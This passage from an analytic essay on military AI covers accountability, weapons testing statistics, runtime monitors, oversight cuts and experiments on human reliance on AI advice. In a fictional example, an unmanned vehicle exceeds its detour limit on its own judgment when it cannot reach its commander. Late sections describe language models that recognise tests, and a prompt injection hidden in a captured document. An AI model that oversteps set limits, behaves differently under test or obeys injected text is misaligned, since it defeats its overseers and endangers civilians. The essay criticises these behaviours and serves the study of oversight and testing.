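They argue that there is no accountability gap, because people make a chain of decisions before any such system goes into action, and so a chain of responsibility always exists. They would place accountability at the level of the military unit, using its established rules and controls, and rely less on one person's ability to override one machine.

The paper illustrates this with a fictional mission in which a commander orders an unmanned vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle must report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The way round would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message asking for guidance, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the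 detour anyway because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier's life. The commander approves when contact returns.

This seems sensible for evacuating the wounded, but it would be alarming in a weapon, because the machine exceeded a limit when it could not reach a human, and approval came only afterwards. If a drone left its permitted rectangle to pursue a vehicle on the same reasoning, later disapproval would not help the people it had hit. A practical check would therefore be to set a limit, cut the communications link and give the machine a good reason to cross the limit, with a weapon passing only if it stays inside.

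The comparison with human subordinates also overlooks accountability. A general can trust a lieutenant with wide discretion partly because the lieutenant will have to explain any departure from orders and may face a court martial, neither of which can deter a machine. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and they want commanders to rely on confidence based on testing instead. But they would also let a machine divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines, and would give robots the equivalent of a rank. Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva group in March 2026 that chains of command and control "will and must always be human". Each machine added to the chain makes it harder to trace an attack to a person who understood what would happen.

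It is true that a chain of human decisions always exists, so a weapon cannot appear on a battlefield without anyone having chosen it. But the people in the chain may not have known enough to deserve blame, and nobody may be able to reconstruct the chain afterwards. Unit-level accountability would have the same weakness as shared responsibility generally unless one person, probably the unit's commander, has to answer for the unit as a whole.

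### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

Sparrow doubted in 2007 that having an officer approve every target, and so take responsibility for the strike, would avoid these difficulties. He described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the icon is wrong, the pilot has decided to fire, but based on a judgement the pilot could not check. Matthias had already noted that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works faster than they can follow.

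Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system look safe without describing what the human does. They compare this to companies exaggerating their care for the environment. They cite Ben Green, who studied rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that such rules let agencies adopt flawed software and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The law can encourage token human oversight. Some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding even a passive person can take a system outside them.

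The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, a nominal reviewer takes the blame for a failure and protects the organisation that bought the system and the company that built it. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a list can easily end up in this position, and automation bias, which experiments have measured, adds to the problem.

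Despite this criticism, human review may stop attacks that the software wrongly recommends if the officer can look at a separate source, take several minutes and refuse without penalty. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to study what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether an intervention changes anything. An auditor could start by checking how many recommendations each reviewer rejected and what happened afterwards to the target and the reviewer. Few refusals could mean that reviewers approve too readily or that the software is very good, so the auditor would also need to run an exercise that includes some recommendations known to be wrong and see how many the reviewers catch.

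If the reviewer could not realistically have refused, the fair response is to question the people higher up who set the pace of approvals and decided what the screen would show. All the theories above support this except blank-check responsibility, under which the reviewer could have agreed in advance to give up this objection. That is a reason to reserve such agreements for senior people who can change the system.

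### What argument can settle

Philosophers and lawyers can establish what counts as accountability. They have good grounds for saying that a forum without records cannot hold anyone to account, and that it would be unjust to convict someone for something they could neither know about nor prevent. They have also shown that a state must still explain a death when no one is criminally responsible for it. Whether future machines could ever bear blame remains open, but that question need not be settled to decide who must keep the drone's records.

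No argument can establish that an army will keep those records, that a reviewer will refuse a bad target, or that a court will hear the case. A ministry could formally adopt every condition described here and still fail to meet any of them in its next war.

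## What engineering tests can show

An army has to run tests to find out how often a particular drone will mistake a dairy lorry for a military vehicle. But tests can't cover every condition a weapon will meet in war, so the main difficulty is deciding how much confidence a few hundred or a few thousand trials justify.

Two US Department of Defense documents describe the process in detail. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, which try a system in realistic wartime conditions, and for live-fire tests, which examine how well it survives attack and how much damage it does. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on the tests that engineers run earlier, while they are still changing the design. The guidebook is not binding and does not claim that its methods are sufficient. It does not cover decision aids that take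 no physical action, whereas the manual defines an AI-enabled system broadly enough to include a program that recommends targets.

### Intended use and operating limits

Testers cannot judge whether a system works until someone has written down what it is for. A requirement that it "recognises military vehicles" is too vague to test. A testable version would say that, over dry, open ground in summer daylight, the system mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one. Testers could then show it civilian vehicles in those conditions and count the mistakes. The guidebook lists vague, inconsistent and untestable requirements among the main obstacles to testing autonomous systems, and recommends that testers help write the requirements. These should state which decisions the machine must make, what information it needs, how to judge whether a decision was good, and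 the conditions in which it must decide.

Soldiers often use weapons in ways their designers never planned. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit buildings, which aircrews learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews could see when the new technique failed and adjust it. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody able to do that, so a new use requires new tests. Similarly, a driverless vehicle that has passed its tests on American roads needs new tests before it is used in Britain, where traffic drives on the left.

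### Checking the data

Machine-learning software learns its rules from examples, so errors in the examples carry over into the weapon. The manual separates the data into four sets. Developers use the training set to teach the model and the validation set to adjust its settings. They share a test set with the government's testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Only the testers hold the independent test set, which shares no examples with the other sets and must include ordinary cases, unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

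The independent test set is needed because a developer who has seen the test data can adjust a model until it passes, perhaps without meaning to, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model will perform on new data. The testers do get access to the training data, so they can look for what is missing. If the invented drone's training pictures include no farm vehicles in snow, the testers can see this before anyone flies it.

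In 2021 Defense One reported remarks by US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental target-recognition program. The program had been trained to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When it was given images from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about a quarter of the time, although its confidence scores were far higher. This account is Simpson's recollection, and the Air Force published no data with it, but it illustrates why a system's confidence score cannot replace a test on independent data.

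### Testing the model when targets are rare

The manual calls for three basic measures of a recogniser. Accuracy is the share of its classifications that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets it finds. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. Precision matters most to civilians because an army may attack whatever the recogniser flags.

A target recogniser can have high accuracy and low precision. Suppose it correctly classifies 95 per cent of targets and 95 per cent of other objects, and that 20 of the 1,000 objects in an area are targets. On average, it would flag 19 targets and 49 other objects, so only about 28 per cent of the objects it flagged would be targets.

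| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other objects | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The recogniser classified 950 of 1,000 objects correctly and found 19 of the 20 targets. But only 19 of the 68 objects it flagged were targets, a precision of 28 per cent. False alarms outnumbered hits because there were far more non-targets than targets.

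If a manufacturer tested the same software on 500 targets and 500 other objects, the software would flag 475 targets and 25 non-targets, and the manufacturer could truthfully report a precision of 95 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask what mix of objects the testers used and how it compares with the mix where the army will fight. To reach 95 per cent precision among the 1,000 objects in the table, the software could raise only one false alarm for its 19 hits. It would have to correctly classify 979 of the 980 non-targets, or 99.9 per cent.

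A second check can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Passing the 68 flagged objects to another sensor with the same 95 per cent reliability would then leave about 18 targets and two or three non-targets. But a camera and a heat sensor may both mistake a lorry with a warm engine for an armoured vehicle. When the sensors share errors like this, the second check removes far fewer false alarms than calculated.

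### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the drone never fails in testing, its true failure rate *p* could be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

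| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |
| 29,956 | just under 0.01% |

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the reliability of the method. If an army tested many drones that each failed exactly 1 per cent of the time, about one in twenty would get through 299 trials without a failure. If a drone fails once, the testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim of a failure rate under 1 per cent.

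Retraining can undermine the calculation. Each time a developer corrects a failed model and tests it again, the new version has another chance of passing by luck. If ten versions each fail 1 per cent of the time, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will complete 299 trials without a failure. The manual allows developers to repeat training until a model reaches the required scores, so the final trials need data that has not been used with any earlier version. According to the manual, training can also produce a different model each time, even from the same data.

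The trials must also be independent. If testers take 299 frames from one video of one tractor, those frames amount to little more than one trial. Testers also need enough trials in each set of conditions they want to make a claim about. Four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and three kinds of camouflage make 60 combinations, and supporting "under 1%" separately for each would take 17,940 clean trials.

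Above all, the rule assumes that the system in the field is the one the testers examined and that it meets the same mix of situations. New terrain can change that mix. A drone might pass 2,995 trials over dry ground and then fail on one in ten lorries in snow, and the testers could not have predicted this from the dry-ground trials.

Enemy deception is worse, because an enemy chooses the situations the drone faces. A paint pattern that fools the drone might appear by chance on one vehicle in a million, but an enemy who finds it can paint it on a hundred vehicles, or on a decoy beside a farmhouse. The average failure rate over ordinary vehicles doesn't measure how hard such a pattern is to find.

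A software update replaces the system that the testers examined. An update that trains the recogniser on images of snow may also make it worse at telling tractors from armoured carriers in summer. If the change is small, the earlier results are a reason to expect similar behaviour, but they no longer come from trials of the weapon in use.

### Simulation and live trials

By the guidebook's estimate, an autonomous system could face billions or even trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic, decoys and enemy action. Only computer simulation can cover much of that range. But simulations rely on simplifying assumptions, and the most realistic live trials are slow, expensive and few.

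The guidebook recommends alternating between simulation and live trials. Engineers start with one component, such as the camera and its recogniser, and run it through very large numbers of simulated situations to find roughly where it begins to fail. They then run their live trials near that boundary, because they learn little from a trial whose result everyone expects. If the live results differ from the simulation, they correct the simulation and run it again. They repeat this with larger assemblies until they are testing the complete weapon.

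For the drone, a million simulated approaches might reveal trouble when a low sun throws long shadows from a parked trailer. The testers could then fly forty approaches at a real trailer in the early morning. These flights would help them find and fix the fault, but they could not use the results in the rule of three to estimate an average failure rate, because they had deliberately chosen hard cases. A million simulated runs without a failure would support a claim of at most three failures in a million only for the simulated farmland. The live flights would have to show how closely it matches real farmland.

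Some methods fall between full simulation and live trials. Engineers can run the software on the weapon's own computer while a simulator supplies the images, which shows whether the software decides in time. They can also fly a real drone against simulated threats, or install the software in a different aircraft whose behaviour they already know well. The manual adds a check on the recogniser after engineers install it on the weapon's computer, because they often compress a model to fit a small processor, which can change its outputs.

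### Testing the whole system against an enemy

A recogniser that passes its tests on its own may still fail as part of a weapon. The manual therefore requires tests of the complete system together with the people who use it. Testers must examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. Measuring how often operators catch a machine's errors requires experiments on people.

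The tests must also include attacks on the AI itself. The manual's rules for live-fire testing cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, evasion, in which an attacker feeds misleading inputs to a finished model, and attempts to extract information from a system by querying it. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, US Navy officer Sean Courtney (2026) argues that the manual should require a friendly "red team" to attack every model before engineers build it into a weapon. The manual makes such attacks optional when the model is tested alone. But Courtney overstates the gap when he treats security testing and operational testing as separate tracks, because the live-fire rules combine them at a later stage.

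Attackers often succeed by doing something the developers never imagined. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes US Marines trying to approach a robot that had been trained to detect people using data of them walking around. Two Marines somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and another dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. It would probably have missed them even if it had been trained on more images of people walking.

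For this reason, surviving a red team is weaker evidence than surviving the same number of ordinary trials. It shows only that particular people, with the time and knowledge they had, did not find an attack that worked. The guidebook acknowledges that simulated attacks depend on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. Courtney quotes the US standards institute NIST, which considers attacks on AI more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

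### Monitoring and retesting

According to the guidebook, complete testing before fielding is often impossible, and many of the most serious failures are very rare. Testing should therefore continue in service, with logs of the system's behaviour, regular exercises and further red-team attacks. The manual requires a plan for monitoring each system, criteria for retesting, and timely detection of data drift (changes in the inputs that make earlier test results less relevant). It also requires test organisations to support ways of returning a system to an earlier version or a safer mode if its performance worsens.

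In war, data drift is easier to detect than errors. Software can detect that the drone's pictures have become whiter and less like its training pictures, but it cannot count how many of the burnt-out vehicles were lorries, because it classified them all as military vehicles. Someone has to examine wreckage or later photographs to find out what the drone hit before the army can calculate a failure rate for actual use.

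In regression testing, engineers rerun earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has become worse. They can rerun fewer tests if they keep critical and non-critical software strictly separate. A new layout for the drone's maintenance screen would then need only brief tests, while a retrained recogniser would need the full set, including the summer trials the earlier version had already passed.

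Systems that keep learning in the field are even harder to test. The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may make it useless on a dirt road. A system can also gradually lose what it learned at the start, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Test results for such a system describe only its behavior at the time of the test, which is the engineering reason for the Geneva draft's limit on weapons that change their own mission parameters.

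### A simple monitor around a complex system

Engineers can also limit the harm when the complex software goes wrong. In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted program called a monitor runs alongside that software, checks a few measurable limits and takes over if the system is about to break one. The invented drone's monitor could check the drone's position against the rectangle, the time against the forty-minute limit and the number of attacks against a maximum. If the recogniser picked out a vehicle fifty metres beyond the boundary, the monitor would turn the drone back, however high the recogniser's confidence score.

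The monitor follows fixed rules and always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a large neural network. They may be able to prove mathematically that its code never permits an attack outside the rectangle. The monitor would also hold the machine to its limits when the machine has a good reason to exceed them and cannot reach its commander, because the monitor's rules make no exception for good reasons.

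But the monitor's few simple rules cannot tell a dairy lorry from an army lorry, which is why the drone needs the learned recogniser. Runtime assurance can therefore enforce limits on area, duration and number of attacks, but it helps much less with the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. It also depends on its sensors, so an enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals could make the drone place a village inside the rectangle.

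The monitor also needs a safe fallback for when it takes over. A test aircraft can fly level until a pilot takes the controls, but a drone that is carrying explosives and has little battery left must land soon, and landing may be dangerous. The guidebook lists other drawbacks, including the difficulty of defining the safe limits, the extra computing and the need to test the monitor itself.

Under the guidebook, weaker evidence about the rest of the system would be enough once a validated monitor is aboard. This makes sense for failures the monitor can detect, such as leaving the permitted area. It should not apply to mistaken identity, which the monitor cannot detect.

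### An assurance case for the drone

The results so far come from different methods and concern different parts of the weapon. Engineers combine them in an assurance case by dividing one main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The main claim in a short case for the drone might be that, over dry, open farmland in summer daylight, the drone and its operator will attack fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles the drone examines.

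| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only inside the rectangle and within forty minutes | Mathematical proof of the monitor's code; test flights under jamming | The position signal is genuine |
| The software mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for military ones | 299 clean trials on vehicles the developers had never seen | The test vehicles resemble those in the area |
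| The operator stops at least 9 in 10 mistaken attacks | 29 clean trials in an exercise | The exercise was as difficult as real use |
| Together they attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Multiplication: 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 | The operator is no more likely to miss the mistakes that the software makes |

The weakest step in this case is the multiplication. The operator looks at the same video as the software, so a lorry under a tarpaulin that confuses one may well confuse the other. In the exercise, the instructors may have used obvious mistakes, such as a bus or a red tractor, and the operators stopped them all. Suppose operators catch only four in ten of the pictures that actually fool the software. The rate of mistaken attacks then rises to 1/100 × 6/10, or six in 1,000, which is six times the limit. The main claim would then be false even if every number in the evidence column were correct.

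The engineers could repair the case by testing the operators on pictures that have fooled the software. They would have to search for these pictures by simulation or with a red team, since the 299 clean trials produced none. Or they could test the drone and operator together on 2,995 civilian vehicles, which would be expensive but would not need the multiplication.

For the parts of a case that concern learned software, the guidebook recommends a method from the University of York, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a list of activities and a template for the argument. Before reporting any score, the drone's engineers would have to explain why their pictures of farm vehicles,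 including vehicles under tarpaulins, were sufficient. This exposes missing kinds of pictures earlier than testing would.

AMLAS covers the learned component and starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. It could support the table's claim about the software, but it would not by itself reveal that the operator and the software share a weakness. York has published separate guidance for complete autonomous systems.

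The best-known criticisms concern safety cases in general and predate AMLAS. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook other evidence. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who had prepared the aircraft's safety case assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some thirty years.

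The guidebook partly answers this criticism by asking engineers to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and reply to them. An army could go further and pay a separate team to find defeaters, since the people who wrote the case have little reason to look for them. The guidebook also says it is hard to judge how much confidence a whole case deserves when parts of it rest on judgement. Courtney reports that each American service sets its own standards for how many trials are enough and which statistical methods are acceptable, so a case that satisfies the Air Force has no formal standing with the Navy.

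### Dogfights over California

In April 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that AI software had flown a fighter aircraft in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. The AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out other aircraft's control software and that the guidebook mentions as a surrogate platform. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights.

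DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if no pilot had needed to take over, 21 flights would support only the conclusion that the failure rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. The actual evidence is weaker because the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the same period, so the flights tested a series of related systems. Perhaps only the last few tested anything close to the final version.

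The flights showed that engineers could alter the software quickly and test it in dangerous manoeuvres without losing an aircraft. That was a large part of their purpose, and the safety pilots made it possible. DARPA did not say which side won the dogfights. The flights also did not test whether the AI could tell lawful from unlawful targets, since it had a single known opponent. At least some of the software had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and the December 2024 manual does not apply to that technique.

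### The office that checks the tests

Manufacturers want their weapons to pass testing, and so do the officials who have spent years buying them. In 1983, Congress created an independent office, led by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee realistic testing and report the results. The office wrote Manual 5000.101, and its director approves exceptions to the manual for programmes under the office's oversight. Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts.

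The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives the official reason for the reorganization. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. In the same memorandum, the department ended the office's contractor support, at least for the first 60 days, and promised to save more than $300 million a year.

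*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings had grown. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that gaps in expertise emerged in electronic warfare, which matters for any drone an enemy will try to jam.

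According to Breaking Defense, the office had 126 civilian posts before the cuts, of which 106 were filled. A table in the GAO report that counts posts by area starts lower, at 89, and shows a fall to 30 followed by a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, though some of the drop came from programmes ending or merging rather than from the loss of staff. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

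These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and GAO did not count AI systems separately. Its warning about risk also comes from the remaining staff, who had lost colleagues and taken on more work. But better evidence would be hard to obtain, because a shortcoming that no tester has documented does not appear in any record.

Critics in Congress say that the department has never justified the cuts. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter urging Hegseth to reverse the reorganisation and asking for the studies behind it and the promised savings. Her office had complained in an earlier letter that the department refused to release the internal review. Removing duplicated work could be a sound reason for the cuts, since each service also has its own test agency, but outsiders cannot judge this without the review.

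The August letter also protested that the office had removed its public annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) names Representative Donald Norcross as the letter's co-author. According to the watchdog group POGO, the department said it removed the reports to strengthen operational security. POGO found in mid-August that the files were still on the site, but without links to them, and it published copies. Taking the reports down makes it harder for the public to check whether a weapon has passed. Test results can help an enemy find a weapon's weaknesses, but the department had already cleared these reports for release.

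In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for better testing, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short cycles. According to GAO, the department fully agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. Warren's office says the department had carried out none of them by the date of the August letter.

### Language models and open-ended use

The Department of Defense's manual does not apply to generative AI, including general-purpose language models, the most widely used AI systems today. The department intends to extend the manual to generative AI when test procedures for it mature. Meanwhile, the armed forces are adopting these systems. Courtney lists a project to give staff access to generative AI at every level of classification, and another to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support.

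A language model has no natural operating limits. Testers can describe the range of pictures the drone's recogniser will receive and count its wrong labels, but people may use the same language model to translate an intercepted message, summarise reports about a suspected headquarters and propose an order of attack. The rule of three requires trials drawn from the situations in which people will use the system, and nobody can list those in advance. Errors are also harder to define. A summary of a ten-page report may contain only true statements and still leave out the one sentence that mentions a school.

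Language models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, and models have become much more capable since. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will pass trials that do not represent its behaviour in service, and adding more trials of the same kind does not help. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Engineers wrote that deception into the program, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it.

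An enemy can also attack a language model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. The model may follow them because it takes instructions in ordinary language. For example, a captured document could contain a line instructing the model to leave a certain building out of its summary.

A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 called for the armed forces to have access to the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney points out that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks. Each new model would need its own trials, so meeting the 30-day target would require much faster testing or less of it.

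Testers can make the problem manageable by approving one task at a time. They might test whether a model correctly extracts map coordinates from a standard form of report, using several thousand reports with known answers, and approve it only for that task. They could also slip some of these reports unmarked into an analyst's ordinary work to make the trials harder to recognise, as long as someone removes the results before they reach a commander. A simple program could compare every coordinate with a list of hospitals and schools and block any match. Like the drone's monitor, this program would be easy to check, but it would protect only the buildings on the list.

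## Experiments on people who supervise AI

The assurance case for the invented drone depended on the assumption that its operator would stop at least nine in ten mistaken attacks. Only experiments on people can show whether that is realistic. Researchers have tested students, cadets and soldiers and found that people sometimes follow wrong advice from AI and sometimes reject good advice. The results depend so heavily on the task that an army cannot simply use a figure from someone else's experiment.

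### What to measure

Suppose a decision-support program sends a reviewer 1,000 recommended targets, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 40 of the wrong ones and approves the other 60. The reviewer also overrules 45 of the 900 correct recommendations.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
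| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The review reduces the share of wrong targets among those attacked from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. But more than half of the rejections are mistakes, and these can also lead to deaths. If one of the 45 targets rejected by mistake is a rocket launcher, it may fire on a town the next day.

The number of errors caught means little on its own. A reviewer who rejected 40 per cent of the list at random would also catch about 40 of the 100 errors. But that reviewer would overrule about 360 correct recommendations as well, and 10 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong, the same share as with no review. Testers therefore need two rates. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person adopts, and underreliance as the share of its correct decisions that the person departs from. Both reviewers have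 an overreliance rate of 60 per cent, but underreliance is 5 per cent for the reviewer in the table and 40 per cent for the one who rejects at random.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. Together, the program and the reviewer handle 895 of the 1,000 cases correctly, five fewer than the program alone, but the army attacks 40 fewer wrong targets. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than people and raised it otherwise.

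Some military software may already be in the first group. Breaking Defense reports that in a US Air Force trial in autumn 2025, at least one AI tool produced more plans than American, British and Canadian personnel, in less time and with fewer errors. The trial did not test people checking the software's work. Even if a reviewer lowers overall accuracy, having one may be worthwhile, because bombing a family is worse than missing a lorry. A ministry that takes this view should state how many missed targets it would accept to prevent one wrong strike.

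Testers also need to measure whether reviewers have enough time, understand the software and can stop an attack. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at five minutes each takes 83 hours. To test understanding, an examiner could show reviewers new pictures and ask which ones the software will misread. To test stopping, testers should measure the time from when the danger appears on the screen until the weapon breaks off, because even if the operator reacts in two seconds, the radio link may take thirty.

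None of these measures covers targets or alternatives that the software never displays. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which the software removes options before the commander knows they exist, from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives to the recommended target. To detect these omissions, a second team would have to draw up its own list from the unfiltered intelligence and compare it with the software's.

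### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, has studied how people use AI advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had ten or seven seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

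In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst and whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds. The estimate was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But a switch could also correct a wrong answer, so these figures don't measure how often the AI misled people. The estimate for people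 with the most knowledge and experience also rests on few respondents, since only 25 of the 9,016 fully answered both factual questions about AI.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

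| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to its summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed after advice from an AI / a human | 6.5% / 6.1% | 12.1% / 11.1% |
| Changed after advice from a well-tested adviser / one still being tested | 8.5% / 4.6% | 11.7% / 11.4% |
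| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The paper does not explain why it gives two sets of switching rates, but in both sets the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

The main finding is how often respondents followed wrong advice in the easy rounds, where they could check the AI against the guide they had been given. The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent look low partly because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They think military education may explain the gap but acknowledge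 that they cannot prove it.

The gap has other possible explanations. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. They also scored 52 per cent on a task with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, though. Respondents' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

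Kahn and colleagues call the failure to follow correct advice algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This is doubtful, because they describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals match all the easy rounds with AI advice. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, half of them easy, and received AI advice in 44 per cent, so they had about 519 easy rounds with advice. The 229 failures therefore probably include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, so there was no reason to change the answer. If they did not, cadets who had scored 77 per cent in practice would have had to be wrong in nearly every round in which the AI was right. The true rate of rejecting good advice could be much lower than the 44 per cent implied by 229 failures in 519 rounds.

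### Random advice about whom to kill

People followed a machine far more often in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as containing enemies and half as containing civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

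The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that it would disagree with them at random in half of the twelve trials. The first experiment involved 135 people in a laboratory and used either a life-sized robot or its image on a screen. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of the time and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1 per cent of the time even when the robot displayed only a line of text.

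Uncertainty explains much of this. In the first experiment, people who reversed their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right, and had no other source to consult. Those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it would have been reasonable if it really had been better, but they were wrong to believe this without evidence.

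Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Their result is best read as a warning about reviewers who have seen a target only briefly and have no other information to check.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

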